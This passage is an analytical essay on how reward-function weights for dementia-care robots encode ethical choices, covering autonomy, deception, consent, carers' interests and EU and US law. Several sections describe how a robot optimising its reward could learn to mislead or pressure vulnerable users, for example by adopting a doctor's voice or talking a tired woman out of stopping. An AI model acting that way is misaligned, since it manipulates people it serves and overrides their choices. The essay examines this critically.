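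Empowerment can also conflict with what someone wants. The 2024 paper gives the example of a family that has fewer holiday options after having a child. An assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason. Similarly, a robot might have a reason to keep a tired woman in the kitchen, because her actions can change more there than in bed. The formula also has no term for her mood. The 2024 method learns by trial and error and has to observe the person's actions. The paper did not test it with real people, with or without dementia.

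Many people with dementia also live with someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies how an assistant that increases one person's influence can reduce a bystander's. If a robot unlocks the front door so that a man with dementia can go for a walk whenever he likes, his wife may no longer be able to leave the house or sleep through the night. The formula can measure either person's influence, so the designer has to decide whose influence counts.

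## Who may set the weights: autonomy, deception and the law

Every choice of weights is an ethical one, including whose influence a robot should increase. The shopping assistant loses 5 points for a step of anger and 5 for a successful instruction. Setting these penalties equal amounts to judging that sparing a woman a moment of anger justifies telling her what to do. In the published systems, researchers made this judgement for everyone the robot might assist.

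### Autonomy first

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot Carers, Ethics, and Older People*, list six values for a care robot: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They give autonomy priority, mainly because they think older people should have the same right as other adults to take risks and make choices their families dislike. If a man has decided against exercise, a robot shouldn't keep nagging him just because his children are worried.

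Their list separates autonomy, choosing one's own goals, from independence, carrying them out without relying on others. Robot designers often treat the two as the same. An assistance penalty protects independence. But a woman who says "Just tell me what to do next" is making an autonomous choice, and if the robot answers with a hint because instructions carry a larger penalty, it overrides her. If autonomy comes first, she should be able to lower the penalty.

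A weighted sum is also a poor way to give autonomy priority, because a high enough chance of finishing a task can outweigh the person's refusal. Sorell and Draper's ranking suggests using a fixed rule instead, so that the robot stops when the person says no.

The framework was written for older people who have capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question. Many people with early dementia still have capacity for everyday decisions. The framework gives less guidance for people who lack it.

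### Wellbeing when capacity fades

One reason to respect people's choices is that they usually know best what is good for them. This reason weakens when a man with dementia can no longer understand what may happen if he skips his heart tablets. He can still feel frightened, bored, comfortable or amused, so it seems reasonable to give his feelings more weight as his capacity to decide declines.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* that people who lose the ability to plan can still value things. A woman who can't arrange a visit to her daughter may still care about being a good mother, which is more than enjoying company. She needs help acting on what she cares about, which a helper who only keeps her cheerful doesn't provide.

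Jaworska's argument supports a separate completion weight for each task, though she doesn't discuss robots. A woman may care a lot about laying the table for guests and very little about folding towels. The shopping assistant's flat 50 points per subtask can't represent that difference.

### Comfort from a machine

*In the Hands of Machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) objects in principle to robots that provide emotional comfort. People want others to care about them, and a robot can't care. If a lonely man feels better because the robot seems fond of him, his comfort depends on a mistake. Sparrow and Sparrow consider it unethical to replace real company with an imitation, even if he enjoys it. They also expect care homes under financial pressure to use robots as a reason to cut human contact.

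Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) are less categorical in *Granny and the Robots*. Their six concerns include deception, infantilisation, reduced human contact and loss of control, but they weigh these against the benefits. They think robots, if introduced carefully, could make older people less dependent and give them more opportunities to meet others.

One reply to the deception objection is that comfort doesn't require a false belief. People enjoy music from a jukebox without thinking it likes them, and a voice can say "Use the pink soap" without being designed to seem caring. This reply is weaker for people with dementia, because some may be unable to remember that the voice belongs to a machine.

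Another reply is that good carers also bend the truth. *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow* (Moharana, Panduro and colleagues, 2019) reports that family carers had learned not to correct someone who is at home and asks to go home, because correction doesn't work. They found it helps more to agree that it's a good idea and add that it is too dark to drive tonight. If this is kind when a wife says it to her husband, it's hard to see why it must be wrong when a robot does. But a robot rewarded for calm would say it whenever it worked, without judging, as a wife can, when the fiction is kind and when her husband deserves the truth.

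The deception objection therefore applies most to rewards based only on good mood, like the Delft robot's, and very little to a reminder to take a tablet. The worry about human contact applies to both. None of the six reward functions compared earlier rewards time with other people, and the handwashing system loses points for calling the carer.

### Earlier wishes and present contentment

A person's wishes before dementia may conflict with what makes them content now. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin (1993) distinguishes *experiential interests*, which concern how life feels, from *critical interests*, which concern what the person thinks makes their life a good one. He discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's who painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novels at random pages, and seemed remarkably happy. Suppose that before her illness she had signed a document refusing treatment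 for any other life-threatening disease. Dworkin argues that doctors should follow it, because only the earlier Margo could judge her life as a whole.

Dresser (1995) disagrees in *Dworkin on Dementia*. Many people have no such plan for their lives, and those who sign these documents know little about what living with dementia will be like. They also lose the chance to change their minds as they find out. The Margo who exists now is the one who can suffer or enjoy herself, so Dresser would protect her present interests.

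This disagreement matters to a robot when someone is content to leave a task undone. In the 2008 handwashing trial, an 89-year-old woman kept politely refusing to use soap. Suppose she had been a nurse and had cared about clean hands all her life. Suppose also that one more prompt has a 40% chance of persuading her and a 30% chance of upsetting her, that an upset counts −5 and a prompt −1, and that using the soap is worth w. (All of this is invented.) The average value of the prompt is

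0.4w − 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.4w − 2.5

so the robot should press her only if w is above 6.25. A designer who follows Dworkin might set w at 10 out of respect for the nurse she was, and the robot would press her. One who follows Dresser would ask what clean hands do for her now. If the answer is a slightly lower risk of infection, w might be 2, and the robot would leave her alone.

For most tasks, however, the two views lead to the same behaviour. Dworkin's argument concerns convictions that shaped a life, and few people hold such convictions about finishing a cup of tea. If a man is content without his tea, neither view gives the robot much reason to press him. Both could justify another reminder about heart tablets, because he would feel the effects of missing them. The views can conflict over things like dressing smartly or keeping religious food rules, which may have mattered deeply to someone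 who no longer notices them.

A sensible default is for the robot to ask once, accept a refusal, and press further only for tasks that someone has singled out for a stated reason. The published reward functions instead favor completing the task by default. Those for the handwashing system and the shopping assistant give a lower score when a task is left undone, whether the person was stuck or didn't want to do it.

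### Consent when capacity fluctuates

Capacity depends on the decision and when it is made. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person can make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. So someone with dementia may be able to choose between two styles of prompting in the morning but not in the evening. Moharana and colleagues mostly worked in the early morning because confusion often grows as the day goes on.

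Weights are at least as hard for a person with dementia to judge as they are for carers, so it would be more realistic to act out two policies, ask her which helper she prefers, and repeat the question on other days. A consistent answer is good evidence of what she wants, even if she never remembers giving it before. Her consent can't cover behaviour that the robot learns afterwards, so someone has to ask her again when its policy changes.

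If she can't make a decision, someone else must make it for her under the 2005 Act. This may be an attorney she appointed earlier, a deputy appointed by a court or, for many everyday matters, the person caring for her. They must act in her best interests, which includes considering her past and present wishes, her values, and whether the decision can wait until she has capacity again. The Act doesn't give priority to either her past or her present wishes.

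*Ethical Robot Design Considerations for Individuals Suffering from a Neurodegenerative Disease* (Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues, 2023) recommends relying on carers' consent or an advance directive when people can't agree to the collection of their data. An advance directive records a person's wishes in case they later lack capacity. But consent to data collection is different from consent to the goals the robot uses that data to pursue.

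They also describe Emma, a care home resident with early dementia who asks a robot for her medicine. She may have forgotten that she already took it, or she may refuse it. Sylvester and colleagues want people to be able to adjust how the robot treats them. This is right in general, but it doesn't settle what to do if Emma turns off her reminders while she is confused.

A directive for a robot could help here. For example, Emma could ask for up to three reminders about her medicine, one about washing, and none about anything else. In England and Wales, binding advance decisions only cover refusals of medical treatment, so her carers would have to consider these wishes but would not have to follow them.

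### Carers' interests in the reward

A proxy has interests too. A husband who hasn't slept properly for months may want a robot that keeps his wife quiet, and he may sincerely believe that this is best for her. Carers' interests deserve some weight, since exhausted carers can't keep providing care, but families should be able to see how much weight they get.

This is fairly easy to see in the handwashing system, because its penalty for calling the carer is a separate number. Other terms are harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues gave anger five times the weight of disengagement so that the shopping assistant would deal with anger first. A care home that only wanted to avoid trouble might choose the same weights, because angry residents are more disruptive than withdrawn ones.

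A time penalty can also change how much help someone gets. Suppose that in getting dressed, a hint works in two steps on average and carries an assistance penalty of 1, while an instruction works in one step and carries an assistance penalty of 5. With a time penalty of 2 per step, the hint loses 1 + 4 = 5 points and the instruction loses 5 + 2 = 7, so the robot gives the hint. If the care home wants everyone at breakfast by nine and raises the time penalty to 6, the hint loses 13 points and the instruction loses 11, so the robot switches to the instruction even though the assistance penalties have not changed. A relative who checked only those penalties would think the robot still favoured independence.

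One safeguard is to keep two scores, one for the person with dementia and one for everyone else, and report both. The care home could still argue for an early breakfast, but it would have to do so openly.

### What carers and people with dementia asked for

Moharana and colleagues spent six months with carers' support groups and dementia centres near San Diego. In their workshops, 13 family carers aged 62 to 85, most of them wives or husbands, built models of robots they would like. Three nursing students also took part.

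Five of the ten resulting robots were mainly meant to relieve the strain of repetition. One carer's mother asked more than twenty times in a ten-minute drive where they were going. Several carers wanted a robot that would answer such questions patiently or steer the conversation to something pleasant. One woman designed a jukebox robot to get her and her husband dancing.

Carers also wanted a robot to be "the bad guy". One man's wife had dementia, cancer and diabetes, and wanted more than ten popsicles a day. He couldn't bear to refuse her, so he wanted the robot to bring a few and then tell her she'd had the last one for today. A woman whose husband disliked taking pills wanted the robot to speak in his doctor's voice. More than half of the carers wanted it to use their own voice, so that the person they cared for would pay attention or feel safe.

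To follow these wishes, the popsicle robot's reward function would need a large weight for diet and a small one for disappointment. The doctor's voice would probably make prompts more effective, and none of the published reward functions penalises misleading someone, so a robot that could choose its voice would learn to use the doctor's. Moharana and colleagues recognise the risk of deception and manipulation. They also found that carers of people in the later stages of dementia wanted the robot to take over more of the interaction, which could leave those people with less human contact.

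The people with dementia didn't design anything in these workshops, and they may want something different. Wang, Sudhama and colleagues (2017), in *Robots to Assist Daily Activities*, used a remote-controlled robot to prompt ten people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's through washing their hands and making tea, while a family carer watched. In interviews, the people with Alzheimer's could see uses for such a robot and were open to the idea, but they didn't want one, while several of the carers did. Ten pairs can't represent everyone, but the difference is a good reason not to ask only carers about the weights.

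### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerability

Hospitals and care homes in France were testing conversational robots with people with Alzheimer's in September 2026, according to Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026). The EU's AI Act already partly applies to such uses. Since February 2025, its *Chapter II* has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

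The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a robot for older people that forces them into activities against their free choice, which can seriously harm their mental health. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover assistive robots in general, and it doesn't require intent to harm. On a related ban on manipulation and deception, the guidelines note that a system may learn deceptive techniques through reinforcement learning simply because these improve its performance.

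A robot that learns to talk a tired woman out of leaving, because it loses 200 points if she stops early, would arguably be exploiting her dementia to change what she does. Keeping her for an extra quarter of an hour once is hardly significant harm. But the Commission's guidelines treat harm to vulnerable people as more serious, and short-lived effects may count if they happen often, so months of daily pressure that left her distressed could break the law. The ban can therefore cover weights that produce extreme behaviour, but it doesn't help anyone choose between an assistance penalty of 3 and one of 8.

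According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 29*, the bans shouldn't affect lawful medical practices such as physical rehabilitation, for example when the person or their legal representative has explicitly consented. Whether a rehabilitation robot can legally press someone to exercise may therefore depend on their legal representative's consent.

The use of the doctor's voice should be judged under the separate ban on deceptive techniques, but that ban also requires significant harm, which persuading a man to take tablets he needs probably doesn't cause. However, Article 50 of the Act has required makers since August 2026 to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. People must be told by the first interaction at the latest, but a person with dementia may forget this before the next one.

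### Rules on reading emotions

The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home resident is neither an employee nor a student, so the ban does not stop a robot from reading emotions in her face. But the robot could break the ban if its camera also read the mood of a nurse working beside her.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Delft robot would therefore count as an emotion recognition system if it used a camera to infer the person's feelings, but not if she rated them herself. Since August 2026, organisations that use such systems have had to inform the people exposed to them. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so this duty applies to a care home but not to a wife who uses the robot at home.

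These rules govern whether a robot may read emotions and whether people know about it, but not what the robot does with the result. A designer may still count anger as −5, −50 or 0 in the reward.

### High-risk duties from December 2027

Emotion recognition is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which brings stricter duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did so partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated), only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

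Once the duties apply, makers will have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider vulnerable groups, and let a human oversee and stop the system. They will also have to write technical documentation, which under Annex IV of the Act must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters. For a robot that learns from rewards, that description includes the reward function and its weights.

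Of these rules, this one comes closest to regulating the choice of weights. It requires the designer to document and explain the weights, but it doesn't require anyone to consult people with dementia about them. The documentation is for authorities and assessors, so families have no general right to read it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

The duty won't apply to many robots. For example, a reminder robot is not high-risk on either ground if it doesn't read emotions and isn't a regulated product. Models on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The regulation leaves open whether new weights count as such a change, although they can alter a robot's behaviour more than a new camera would.

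### When the robot is a medical device

In both the EU and the US, whether a robot counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for, which regulators judge largely from its labels and advertising. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products meant to treat or alleviate disease, or to compensate for a disability. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products meant to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the function of the body.

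| The maker presents the robot as | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| A companion that chats and plays music | Not a medical device | Not a medical device |
| An aid that prompts people with dementia through daily tasks | Arguably a medical device, because it compensates for a disability | Possibly a medical device, but regulators may not enforce the rules |
| A treatment that slows dementia | Medical device | Medical device |

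The same robot could appear in any of these rows. If a company advertised the shopping assistant by citing Yuan and colleagues' hope that minimal help might slow dementia, the assistant would probably become a medical device, even if its weights stayed the same.

In the EU, a medical device counts as high-risk AI only if it needs an outside assessment. A robot that only gives prompts would probably fall into the lowest-risk class, in which makers usually assess their own products. The 2026 regulation also excludes AI that only provides non-safety "user assistance" from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. That exclusion might not cover a robot that manages someone's heart tablets.

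Medical-device law limits the choice of weights on safety grounds. An EU maker must show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the handwashing system's penalty of 1000 for calling the carer should fail that test. But if two safe sets of weights differ only in whether the user gets more hints or more instructions, the law doesn't require either one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks similar questions about safety and effectiveness. *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) says the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for low-risk software that helps people manage a condition without suggesting specific treatment. This could cover many prompting robots. When the FDA does review an AI device, it can also approve a plan for later changes. A maker could use such a plan to set limits within which a therapist or family may adjust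 the weights, but US law doesn't require the maker to offer that choice.
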